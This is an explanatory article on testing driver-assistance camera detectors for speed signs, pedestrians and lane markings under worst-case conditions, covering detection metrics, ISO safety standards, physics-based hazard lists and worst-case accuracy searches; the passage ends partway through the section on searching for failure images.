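# Testing driver-assistance cameras on worst-case scenarios: how sign and object detectors are evaluated, and what the results prove about safety

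## How a driver-assistance camera reads the road, and what counts as a worst case

A driver-assistance system warns the driver, brakes, steers or controls speed while the driver stays responsible for the car. Many of these systems depend on one camera behind the top of the windscreen. *Composition and Application of Current Advanced Driving Assistance System* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists forward collision warning, traffic sign recognition and lane departure warning among them.

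Neural networks do most of the recognition. They perform well on average but can fail in glare, fog or darkness, on damaged signs, or in scenes that were rare in their training images. Before a car goes on sale, somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough in those conditions, and engineers and regulators do not agree on what evidence that decision should rest on.

Three functions illustrate the problem:

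- Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the speed limit from the camera, a map or both, and warns the driver or limits the car's speed.
- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when a collision appears imminent.
- Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts towards a lane marking.

### The driver's part

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. According to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, the driver is fully responsible at levels 0, 1 and 2. At level 0, the car only warns the driver or intervenes briefly. At level 1, it continuously controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both. The system takes over the driving only at level 3 and above.

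AEB and lane keeping assistance fit this scheme loosely. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes them because they intervene only briefly. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a summary chart, gives AEB as an example of level 0. The driver's duty is the same either way. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The levels assign responsibility but don't measure how well the camera works or how closely people watch the road.

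### From the windscreen to the network

The perception pipeline is the series of steps that turns a camera frame into a list of signs, objects and lanes. For example, a frame taken at dusk on a wet road might contain an 80 km/h sign at the right-hand edge, a car ahead and a white line on either side.

Light reaches the sensor through the windscreen and the lens, and both can distort it. Braun (2022), in *Automotive mass production of camera systems*, argues that camera quality is a key part of the safety argument for the whole system. The paper also discusses the windscreen's influence and the limits that factories should set when they inspect finished cameras. A camera near the edge of those limits can give the network a poorer picture than the development car's camera did.

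An image signal processor turns the sensor's raw signal into a colour picture by filling in the missing colours at each pixel, reducing noise, and adjusting white balance and contrast. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) describes how each step can degrade the image. Strong noise reduction removes fine detail along with the noise. Underexposure leaves too little contrast, and overexposure destroys detail in the bright areas. The processor also calculates the exposure for the next frame from the current one, so the camera may produce a few washed-out frames when the car leaves a tunnel. White balance matters for lane markings because yellow and white ones are hard to tell apart under orange sodium street lamps.

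Manufacturers have traditionally tuned these settings for human eyes. Yahiaoui and colleagues, who worked at the camera supplier Valeo, improved a pedestrian detector's accuracy by 14% just by adjusting image sharpening. They call their results preliminary, but a network's score evidently depends on the camera settings as well as the network itself.

### Boxes, classes and scores

The processed picture goes to a detector, a network that outputs each object's location, type and confidence score. Most detectors in cars are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. Depending on its weights, a filter may respond to vertical edges or to a border between red and white. The next layer applies its own filters to those responses. After several layers,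 some filters respond to whole shapes, such as a red ring with digits inside.

Older detectors first proposed regions that might contain an object, then classified each region. *You Only Look Once* (2015) replaced these two steps with a single pass. The network divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts a few boxes, a confidence for each box, and a probability for each class, assuming an object is present. A box's final score for a class is its confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a confidence of 0.8 and a speed-sign probability of 0.9 give 0.72. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), the original network used a seven-by-seven grid with 30 values per cell, including five for each of two boxes and 20 class probabilities.

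Neighbouring cells often propose boxes for the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a recent version of the network to produce one box per object, which makes the clean-up unnecessary. They also explain that earlier training methods could leave out the smallest objects altogether, because no point of the network's coarse internal grid fell inside their boxes. This matters for road signs, which look small from a distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 60 cm across spans 20 pixels at 30 metres and only 10 at 60 metres.

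### Signs, tracks, lanes and maps

ISA has to find the sign and then read the number on it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe a complete sign-reading pipeline in which the steps after detection are easy to follow. Their research system runs on a small NVIDIA computer, and they trained it on images from Indian roads at night and in bad weather, so its scores do not describe any car on sale.

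Their detector only locates signs, marking each with a box. The software crops each sign with a margin around it and passes the crop to a second network, a classifier, which assigns it one of 41 categories. The detector runs on every third frame, and a tracker carries the boxes forward in between. The tracker also links the boxes over time, so the sign in one frame and the slightly larger sign three frames later count as the same object.

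Tracking also steadies the label, which would otherwise flicker, for example between 60 and 80. The software stores the last five classifications of each sign and locks a label that appears at least three times among them with high enough average confidence. It then replaces that label only if another appears as often and with clearly higher confidence. On a video of dense city traffic, this raised the share of signs with the correct label from 64.75% to 75.33%. However, the software can lock a wrong label. It may also fail to lock a label before a briefly visible sign, such as one on an exit ramp, leaves the picture, because the car travels about four metres between detections at 71 km/h.

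The system must also determine whether the sign applies to the car. A speed limit for an exit ramp does not apply to a driver who stays on the motorway. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage that estimates how much of the sign is hidden, how readable it is and whether it is relevant to the car's own road. This method uses a laser scanner, which most cars with driver assistance lack, as well as a camera.

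A lane estimator marks points along each painted line and fits a curve through them, because a box around a long line would be of little use. The curve could be, for example, *x = a + bz + cz²*, where *z* is the distance ahead and *x* is the sideways position. The value of *a* gives the gap between the car and the line, *b* the angle at which the car approaches it, and *c* the bend in the road.

At the end of the chain, software combines these results with other information and passes them to the three functions:

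- For ISA it compares the sign with the speed limit that a digital map holds for the car's position. The map helps where a limit applies without a sign. The camera helps where roadworks have made the map out of date. When the two disagree, the designer's rule decides, and a good map can hide a poor camera in a test of the whole function.
- For AEB it estimates the distance to the object ahead and the closing speed. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h with 28 metres to go has about two seconds left. If the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop. At 100 km/h it needs about 48, so the detector has to find the obstacle much earlier.
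- For lane keeping it divides the gap to the line by the sideways speed. A car 40 cm from the line that drifts at 20 cm per second will reach it in two seconds, if the estimated line is in the right place.

### How testers score a detector

To score a detector, people first draw the true boxes on the test images by hand. A computer then divides the area that a predicted box shares with a true box by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union, and a detection usually counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5. If the true box is 40 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the ratio is 0.6 and the detection counts. Small objects leave less room for error. If the boxes are 12 pixels square, a shift of five pixels lowers the ratio to 0.41, so the object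 counts as missed and the prediction as a false alarm.

A detector can miss a real object, which is a false negative, or report an object that is not there, which is a false positive. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the score threshold, the confidence below which the system discards a detection.

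In a hypothetical test with five real signs, a detector produces seven boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The boxes at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 each match a real sign, the other three match nothing, and the fifth sign gets no box.

| Threshold | Correct detections | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
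| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 57% | 80% |

A lower threshold finds more of the signs and, as a rule, lets in more false alarms. No threshold recovers the fifth sign.

The right detection threshold depends on the function. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses a stopped car, the driver loses its help when it is most needed. If it detects a car that is not there, it brakes hard with traffic behind. When intelligent speed assistance (ISA) misreads a sign, it usually just shows the wrong limit on the dashboard, but the error is more serious if the function also limits the car's speed. Designers can require confirmation over several frames or from a second sensor before the car brakes. Li and colleagues note that radar usually works together with a camera or laser scanner.

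Average precision does not depend on a single choice of threshold. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that testers rank the detections by score, gradually lower the threshold, and treat precision as a function of recall. In the example, precision is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67 at the four points where the detector finds another real sign, and counts as zero for the sign it never finds. The average over the five signs is 0.68. If the same detector scored 0.80 on pedestrians, its mean average precision over the two classes would be 0.74. Some benchmarks also average over increasingly strict overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95.

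Average precision is a good way to rank networks, but a detector in a car runs with particular thresholds, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that average precision gives relatively little information about the absolute performance of one configuration. It also gives a missed pedestrian at 10 metres the same weight as one at 80, which is one reason researchers have proposed other scores.

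### Five kinds of worst case

The conditions that cause a camera to misread the road fall into five broad kinds. Engineers who follow ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough to be safe, call them triggering conditions.

| Kind | Signs | Objects | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light or weather | A speed sign on an unlit road | A pedestrian in dark clothes on a rainy night | Wet asphalt that reflects headlamps and hides the line |
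| Dirty or dazzled camera | A water drop over the part of the image with the sign | Low sun that washes out the car ahead | Stray light that makes markings fade into the road |
| Damaged or unusual object | A faded 80 that resembles a 60 | A lorry on its side | A line that traffic has worn away |
| Rare scene | A speed sign on the back of a lorry | People on foot on a motorway after a crash | Old and temporary lines that cross at roadworks |
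| Deliberate alteration | A sticker that changes how the network reads a digit | A printed pattern that hides a person from the detector | Tape that imitates a lane marking |

Poor light can affect detection more than classification. On unlit rural roads, the detector in Mishra and colleagues' system missed many signs against the dark background, but the classifier still did fairly well on the signs it received. The researchers conclude that better night-time detection would help more than better classification.

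Some camera faults can be measured in the laboratory. IEEE (2024) sets out standard test methods for the image quality of automotive cameras. One of its measures is flare, which Electronic Specifier's *What is the IEEE 2020-2024 standard?* defines as light that reaches the sensor by any route other than the intended one through the lens. Dirt is a more ordinary problem, and Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, warns car owners that recognition may fail if something covers the sensor or the sign.

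Unusual and rare things are hard to recognize because the network has had few or no examples to learn from. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images in 454 sign categories, compared with 43 categories in a well-known German dataset, and they still treat rare categories as a separate challenge. A classifier with a fixed list of categories cannot correctly label a sign outside that list, and Mishra and colleagues found that theirs tended to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

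Deliberate alteration differs from the rest because a person picks the change that does the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. An attacker can also target the camera itself. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the security of image processing in automated vehicles, includes an attack that blinds the sensor.

These conditions can occur together. Mishra and colleagues' rain video had drops on the lens, bright reflections from the road and low contrast all at once. Testing ten conditions separately at three levels of severity takes 30 tests, but testing every pair takes 405 and every group of three takes 3,240, so no tester covers every combination by hand.

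### Three meanings of "worst case"

Worst-case evaluation means testing under the most adverse conditions in a stated set and reporting that result as well as the average. The result depends heavily on the set, and people use the term for three different things.

A worst case can mean the worst result in a test set. Mishra and colleagues tested their system on four videos, and which one was worst depends on the score used. Detection was worst on the unlit rural road, with a mean average precision of 56.6% against 73.1% in dense city traffic. Labelling was worst in the video with unfamiliar signs, at 37% correct against 75%. Pooling all four videos gives about 73% correct, which hides the 37% result almost completely, because the city video contains 53,231 of the 62,707 labelled signs.

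The worst result in a test set also depends on which images the collectors left out. The image collection that Mishra and colleagues used for training omits frames with severe glare or motion blur. When they ran three existing sign recognition networks on every frame of the source videos, mean average precision was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on the still images, even though the cameras and roads were the same. The result comes from one country's roads, and the tests ran each network frame by frame, without a tracker to smooth its detections across frames.

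"Worst case" can also mean the worst in a defined range. The tester chooses a quantity, such as visibility in fog, sets limits, such as 50 to 500 metres, and looks for the detector's lowest score between them. Testers often use a perturbation, a controlled alteration to an image such as added blur or noise. In *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023) varied eight parts of the image processing and ran 14 detection models on the resulting images. Moving away from the default settings reduced performance, and some models were more sensitive than others. Such tests cover conditions that no one photographed, but only within the chosen limits. Molloy and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, so they did not test combinations, and they used only images with ample daylight.

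The most demanding meaning of "worst case" is the worst scene that the road can produce. A manufacturer can narrow this by stating an operating domain of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the function is designed, but even inside that domain nobody can list every sign, obstacle and reflection. If a detector fails on one real scene, the worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse. A failure under artificial fog does not show even this, because real fog may never look like it. Test results therefore need a further argument, which engineers call a safety case, to support claims about the road as a whole.

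There are four main approaches to showing that such a system is safe before sale: test it against a list of known hazards, search for images on which the network fails, test the finished car, or assume that the camera will fail and limit the harm. Their supporters disagree on whether artificial worst cases predict failures on real roads, and on whether to count frames, kilometres, events or collisions. They also disagree on how much a finite set of tests can prove, and whether warnings and attentive drivers make up for what the camera misses.

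## The case for testing a list of known hazardous conditions

Standards bodies and many manufacturers hold that engineers can identify in advance most of the conditions that make a camera fail, and should test each one. The manufacturer first states the operating domain. Engineers then work out what can go wrong within it, test each condition against a threshold set beforehand, and change the design where it fails. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer collects incidents from the road and adds new conditions to the list, so fewer remain unknown over time.

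Supporters contrast testing a list of hazardous conditions with driving test cars until their safety record looks good. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites an estimate that an automated car would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate its safety this way, and notes that engineers would have to repeat the drive after changing the system. Even a very long drive may miss an important condition. Engineers can rerun a list of tests after every software update, an inspector can read it, and a failed test points to a cause. A list also helps early in development, when the team is still choosing sensors.

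### What each standard covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main documents. They are voluntary, and each deals with a different source of danger.

| Document | Edition | Subject | Example for a speed-sign function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A software error freezes the camera picture |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Systems without faults that perform inadequately | Low sun hides the digits on a sign |
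| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components and their data | The training images include no signs in low sun |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cyberattacks | Someone alters a sign to fool the network |

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Hazards below A are labeled QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough. The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

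A camera with no defect can still miss a sign in fog. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this problem. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings. The standard applies especially to emergency intervention systems and to automation levels 1 to 5. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO now lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

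The standard describes harm as the result of a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the system and produces hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if somebody is in danger at that moment and nobody regains control in time. In an example from ISO (2022), a level 2 motorway system includes a camera that watches the driver. One condition makes the car steer wrongly while another stops the camera from detecting inattention. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver.

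ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for learned components. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements for training and test data. The developer treats a dataset much like any other safety-relevant part, with its own requirements, design, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. Each safety requirement for the network must link to a requirement for the data, and the link must be traceable in both directions. If the network has to read signs with the sun close behind them, the dataset specification has to call for such pictures. An inspector should also be able to start from the pictures and find the requirement they serve.

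The specification covers testing of the network alone, the network together with the steps before and after it, and the complete system. Developers must keep monitoring after release, and a modified network needs new approval before it is used on the road again.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. This gives four areas, here with a speed-sign camera as the example:

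| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A clean sign in daylight, which the camera reads | A sign against low sun, which the camera misses |
| **Unknown** | A foreign sign that nobody tested but the camera would read | A reflection that nobody has thought of and that turns a 60 into an 80 |

Engineers work to shrink both the known and unknown sets of hazardous scenarios. When they discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from the unknown set to the known one. They then improve the system or restrict its use so that the scenario is no longer hazardous. A list of known hazards that grows during development can therefore be a good sign.

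Under the standard, engineers identify hazards and set acceptance criteria before they analyse triggering conditions. They then modify the design, evaluate the known scenarios, and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones before they recommend release.

An acceptance criterion can be a number or a comparison. ISO gives the example of one accident per a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but does not specify the number of kilometres. For lane keeping, it suggests comparing an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same standard with very different thresholds.

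### Deriving camera tests from physics

The hardest step is producing the list. The Japanese association, whose framework reached version 4.0 in March 2026, starts from the physics of the sensor. Engineers could instead collect scenes from traffic recordings and accident reports, but that list would depend on what happened to be recorded.

Weather and traffic combine in endless ways, so this approach divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and looks for the physical causes that can disturb each one. A camera works with visible light, so every optical disturbance must act on light somewhere between its source and the sensor. "Rain" is too vague a category, because drops on the windscreen bend light, drops in the air lower contrast, and water on the road reflects lamps.

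The association arranges the causes in a matrix. The rows list causes in the car and its sensor, in the surroundings, and in the object that the camera should recognise. The columns list the stages the picture passes through, from the optics through the image sensor and processing to detection and tracking. Symbols mark each effect as small, medium or large. Reflections inside the lens, mud in front of the camera and worn lane lines are rated as having a large effect, and late-afternoon sun from ahead a medium one. For traffic signs, the causes rated as having a large effect include dirt and flickering LED displays.

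Engineers turn each entry into tests in three stages. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car cutting in ahead in fog. A logical scenario adds ranges for speed, distance and visibility. A concrete scenario fixes one value from each range. The ranges come from regulations or statistics on the environment. One regulatory limit cited in the framework is the closure of roads when visibility falls below 50 metres, which would make 50 metres the lowest visibility in a fog test.

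Fog shows how the physics enters. The association uses a standard formula for the brightness *L* that reaches the camera:

*L = L₀e^(−σd) + L_f(1 − e^(−σd))*

*L₀* is the brightness of the object in clear air, *L_f* is the brightness of the surrounding fog, *d* is the distance in metres, and *σ* is the rate at which the air weakens light. As *d* or *σ* increases, the first term shrinks, the second grows, and the object approaches the colour of the fog. The object keeps a fraction *e^(−σd)* of its original contrast. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a visibility of 50 metres corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.06. An object at 25 metres then keeps 22% of its contrast, and one at 40 metres keeps 9%.

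To make the test harder, the association gives the object the same colour as its background, as with a grey car on asphalt or a white car against snow. The formula shows how faint the object becomes, but testing is still needed to find out how faint it can be before a given network fails to detect it.

The association wrote the framework for level 3 and above, where no driver supervises the system. A car passes if it avoids collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, even when its sensors are disturbed. This criterion applies to the whole system, so a car can pass because its radar detected something the camera missed. The worked camera scenarios cover other vehicles and lane keeping, but not speed signs. But the optics are the same for driver assistance, so engineers can apply the method to ISA.

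### A speed sign against low winter sun

Suppose an ISA function sets the speed of the cruise control. The car is driving at 100 km/h on a rural road towards roadworks, where the road authority put up a 60 km/h sign last week. The digital map still gives the limit as 100. The sun is a few degrees above the horizon, close to the sign in the camera's view. The mechanism below follows the association's model of saturation, and the numbers are illustrative.

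To convert sunlight to pixel values, the model multiplies the brightness of the scene by the exposure time, the gain and some constants of the camera. The camera sets its exposure using an area that is mostly dark road, so the exposure suits the road. At this setting, the sensor saturates at a brightness of 8,000 candela per square metre and records anything brighter as the same white.

The face of the sign is in shadow. Its white background has a brightness of 1,500, and its black digits have a brightness of 150. Sunlight scattered in the windscreen and lens adds 9,000 to both, so the sensor receives 10,500 from the background and 9,150 from the digits. Both exceed the sensor's maximum of 8,000, so the digits disappear.

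The camera then halves its exposure, which raises the limit to 16,000. The digits are visible again but faint. Contrast, measured as the difference between the two values divided by their sum, is 82% without the glare and 7% with it. A network trained on clear signs may not recognise this one.

The 60 cm sign from the earlier example spans 15 pixels at 40 metres. If the classifier needs the sign to be at least that large, and the sign leaves the picture at 10 metres, the system can read it only over the 30 metres in between, which the car covers in 1.1 seconds. A detector that runs ten times a second gets about 11 attempts. If glare spoils nine of them, only two readings remain, too few to confirm the 60 speed limit under the three-out-of-five rule in Mishra and colleagues' system.

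The function keeps the old limit of 100 km/h. The map also lists 100, so comparing the two sources reveals no conflict, and the car continues at 100 km/h through a 60 km/h zone. No part is broken, so the case falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

**Severity, exposure and controllability.** Engineers rate severity from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive. Assuming a one-second reaction time and the same braking as in the earlier AEB example, a driver at 60 km/h can stop within about 34 metres if somebody steps into the road. A driver at 100 km/h would still be travelling at about 93 km/h after that distance. An S3 rating is therefore reasonable where road workers are present.

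Exposure is rated from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. Low sun is common in northern winters. In Stockholm, the sun is only about seven degrees above the horizon at noon on the shortest day. But the hazard also requires a lower speed limit, an outdated map and a road that points towards the sun, so a rating of E2, low probability, is defensible.

Controllability ratings run from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The driver can read the sign and brake, which suggests C1 (simply controllable), but the sun that blinds the camera also makes it harder for the driver to see, so the rating could be C2 (normally controllable).

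In the ISO 26262 table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, S3 with E2 and C2 gives ASIL A, while C1 gives QM. Whether a fault with the same effect would get an ASIL therefore depends on how well the assessor thinks drivers see in glare. The SOTIF analysis has a lower threshold for further work. Abbaspour and colleagues assess the remaining risk when severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here with either C1 or C2.

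**Test parameters.** A tester could vary five quantities:

| Quantity | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the sun | 2, 4, 7, 10 and 15 degrees | 5 |
| Sideways angle between sun and road | −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees | 5 |
| Windscreen | Clean, dusty, scratched | 3 |
| Sign | New, faded, dirty | 3 |
| Speed of the car | 60, 80 and 100 km/h | 3 |

These values give 675 combinations. Engineers could not test all of them on a track because they cannot control the sun's elevation, so most would have to run in simulation. They would then have to show that the simulated glare matches real glare. The association devotes a long annex to comparing virtual and real sensors, first in ideal conditions and then with disturbances, and describes the figures there as not definitive.

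Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptance criterion. Suppose the manufacturer adopts this figure and allots a tenth of it, or 0.1 events, to low sun. A car that passes a sign lowering the speed limit every 20 km passes 50,000 of them in a million kilometres. If the sun is in the critical position at 1% of these signs, that leaves 500. If the map gives the wrong limit at 5% of those, 25 are left, and if the driver overlooks one in ten, 2.5 are left. The camera may therefore miss at most 4% of signs in low sun, because 4% of 2.5 is 0.1.

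So the criterion could be that the function reads at least 96% of signs correctly before the car passes them. The manufacturer could also set a minimum for the worst of the 675 combinations. The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to set it. If glare makes drivers overlook one sign in five instead of one in ten, the camera can be allowed to miss only 2% of signs instead of 4%.

If the function fails, engineers following ISO 21448 can change the system, restrict the function, hand control back to the driver, or take measures against misuse. They could fit a sensor that copes with a wider range of brightness or train the network on faint signs. They could also make the function recognise the glare and show "limit unknown" instead of 100. They would then run the tests again.

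### Pedestrians at night and lane markings in rain

AEB and lane keeping need lists of their own. For a pedestrian at night, the main conditions are:

- Dark clothes against a dark background, which leave little contrast.
- Oncoming headlamps, which saturate part of the picture and cause the camera to darken the rest.
- A person who walks across the road while the camera uses a long exposure, which blurs the outline.
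- A position near the edge of the picture, where the lens passes less light.
- A parked car, umbrella or bicycle that hides part of the body.

For lane markings in rain, they are:

- A film of water that reflects lamps and looks brighter than the paint.
- Drops on the windscreen that bend the line, or a wiper that crosses it.
- Spray from the vehicle ahead, which hides one stretch of road.
- Worn paint beside wheel tracks or road joints that resemble a line.
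- Dirt or fallen leaves that cover part of the line.

Most of these appear in some form in the association's matrix. Each would go through the same steps as the speed sign, although the ratings would differ. A driver has seconds to notice a wrong speed limit but may have no time to react to a pedestrian whom AEB misses.

### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that manufacturers often leave components off the list that belong on it. If the ISO 26262 analysis rates a hazard QM, a team may conclude that the perception software that could cause it needs no further safety work. This conclusion can seem reasonable at level 2 because the driver is responsible for catching errors.

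Their counterexample is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but the software wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then follows a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

The researchers rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. Under ISO 26262 this gives a rating of QM, and they record the hazard as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the system in the right place. Under ISO 21448 the same severity and controllability ratings require an assessment of the remaining risk. The driver is a weak safeguard here because the car's offer to activate the system persuades them to let go of the wheel.

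The example supports the claim that a QM rating does not settle the SOTIF question, but it does not show how often such components cause danger. The researchers assume, rather than measure, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

They also derive sample requirements, which show how hard it is to write good ones. The software must decide correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its operating domain, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a decision, the software makes at least 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and it could get 1,800 of them wrong and still meet the 99% requirement. The ten-hour limit is much stricter, so a team that tested only the percentage could pass a poor system. The researchers present the list as a proof of concept.

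### Weaknesses of the network itself

Sun, fog and dirt act on the picture. Other hazards come from the way neural networks learn and compute. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, examined five of these:

- **Generalisation:** the network fails on things that differ from its training images.
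- **Efficiency:** it needs so much computing power that its answer may come too late.
- **Explainability:** engineers cannot trace why it gave an answer.
- **Plausibility:** it reports impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, with high confidence.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the picture, whether accidental or deliberate, cause errors.

The researchers assessed each weakness using both the ISO 26262 hazard rating and the ISO/SAE 21434 threat assessment. In the threat assessment, poor generalisation and poor robustness produced high risks, while slow computation produced medium and low ones. Implausible outputs seemed less serious as accidental failures than as weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

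A sticker placed as an attack and a patch of dirt may trigger the same weakness in the network, but ISO 21448 covers the dirt and leaves the attack to another standard. With the work divided this way, two teams could study the same defect separately, and each could underestimate it.

The ratings are weak evidence. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They also assumed a car at level 3 or above. They rated the hazard for robustness as uncontrollable because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, so that rating does not apply to driver assistance.

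### Can a list ever be complete?

The main objection to such a list is that it contains only the conditions somebody thought of, so a manufacturer can sell a car that passes every test and still fails in a scene nobody imagined.

Supporters of the standards reply that the standards do not claim to remove all risk. ISO 21448 aims at the absence of unreasonable risk, and the UN principle behind the Japanese framework concerns accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The framework does not test for other events, and relies on mitigation, learning and insurance to deal with them.

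Physics also limits the number of ways light can interfere with a camera, even if the number of scenes is endless. If the tests cover saturation itself, their designers don't need to imagine every bright object on the road. The association uses accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan to check its traffic scenarios for gaps.

Finally, new hazards can be added to the list. ISO 21448 has a separate stage for unknown hazardous scenarios, and its 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release. The Japanese framework requires manufacturers to analyse the root cause of incidents and apply the results to design and software.

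The physical argument is strong for single optical causes and weaker for combinations. The association acknowledges that rain in the air and drops on the sensor cover can occur together, but treats them as mutually exclusive to keep the evaluation systematic. Mishra and colleagues' rain video contained both. The camera list is also harder to check against real events than the traffic scenarios are, because public driving data often lack the causes of perception errors, as the association notes.

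Learning from incidents has a particular weakness in driver assistance. If the camera misses a 60 sign and the driver slows down anyway, the error may go unreported. It would then be discovered only if the car recorded it or something worse happened, and by that time drivers would already have been exposed to the hazard.

Physics also can't predict how a network will interpret the image a camera records. The association describes recognition with classical image-processing methods because no single model fits all the systems in use. Its matrix has a column for objects that were missing from the training data, but optics can't identify those objects. A network may also read a perfectly exposed 60 speed-limit sign as an 80 because of a pattern it learned by accident. Engineers can add that failure to the list only after they find it, for example with an automated search.

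## The case for searching for the images on which the network fails

Because a neural network can learn misleading patterns by accident, researchers who study robustness and software testing doubt that engineers can foresee where it will fail. They conclude that testing should involve a search for failures. A computer alters a picture, runs the network on it, and builds on the alterations that make the network's answer worse.

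Engineers can run such a search without knowing why the network fails, but they do have to state which alterations it may use.

### Worst-case accuracy

Suppose *x* is a photograph of a 60 km/h sign, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the network. *T* is a way of changing the photograph, such as adding fog, and *s* is its setting, here the visibility. Within a chosen range *S*, such as the earlier 50 to 500 metres, the tester looks for the setting that gives the largest error *E*:

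*s_worst = the s in S that maximises E(f(T(x, s)), y)*

*E* is usually a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that confidence, which is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. The computer can therefore measure its progress towards a failure while the network still gives the right answer.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures that stay correct at every setting:

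*worst-case accuracy = share of pictures x with f(T(x, s)) = y for every s in S*

One failure at any setting is enough to disqualify a picture. Average accuracy counts each combination of picture and setting separately, so it does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a tester shows a network 100 signs under 20 conditions each, and the network makes 100 errors in the 2,000 tests. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy could be 95% or zero:

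| Where the 100 errors fall | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst single condition | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signs fail in all 20 conditions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All 100 signs fail in the same condition | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Each sign fails once, with five failures per condition | 95% | 95% | 0% |

In the first case, the network reliably reads 95 of the 100 signs but cannot read the other five, which may be badly faded. In the second, it fails completely in one condition, such as dense fog, and anyone who tests the conditions one by one will notice. The third case is easy to miss because the network scores 95% in every condition, just as in the first, but every sign goes unread in at least one of the 20 conditions.

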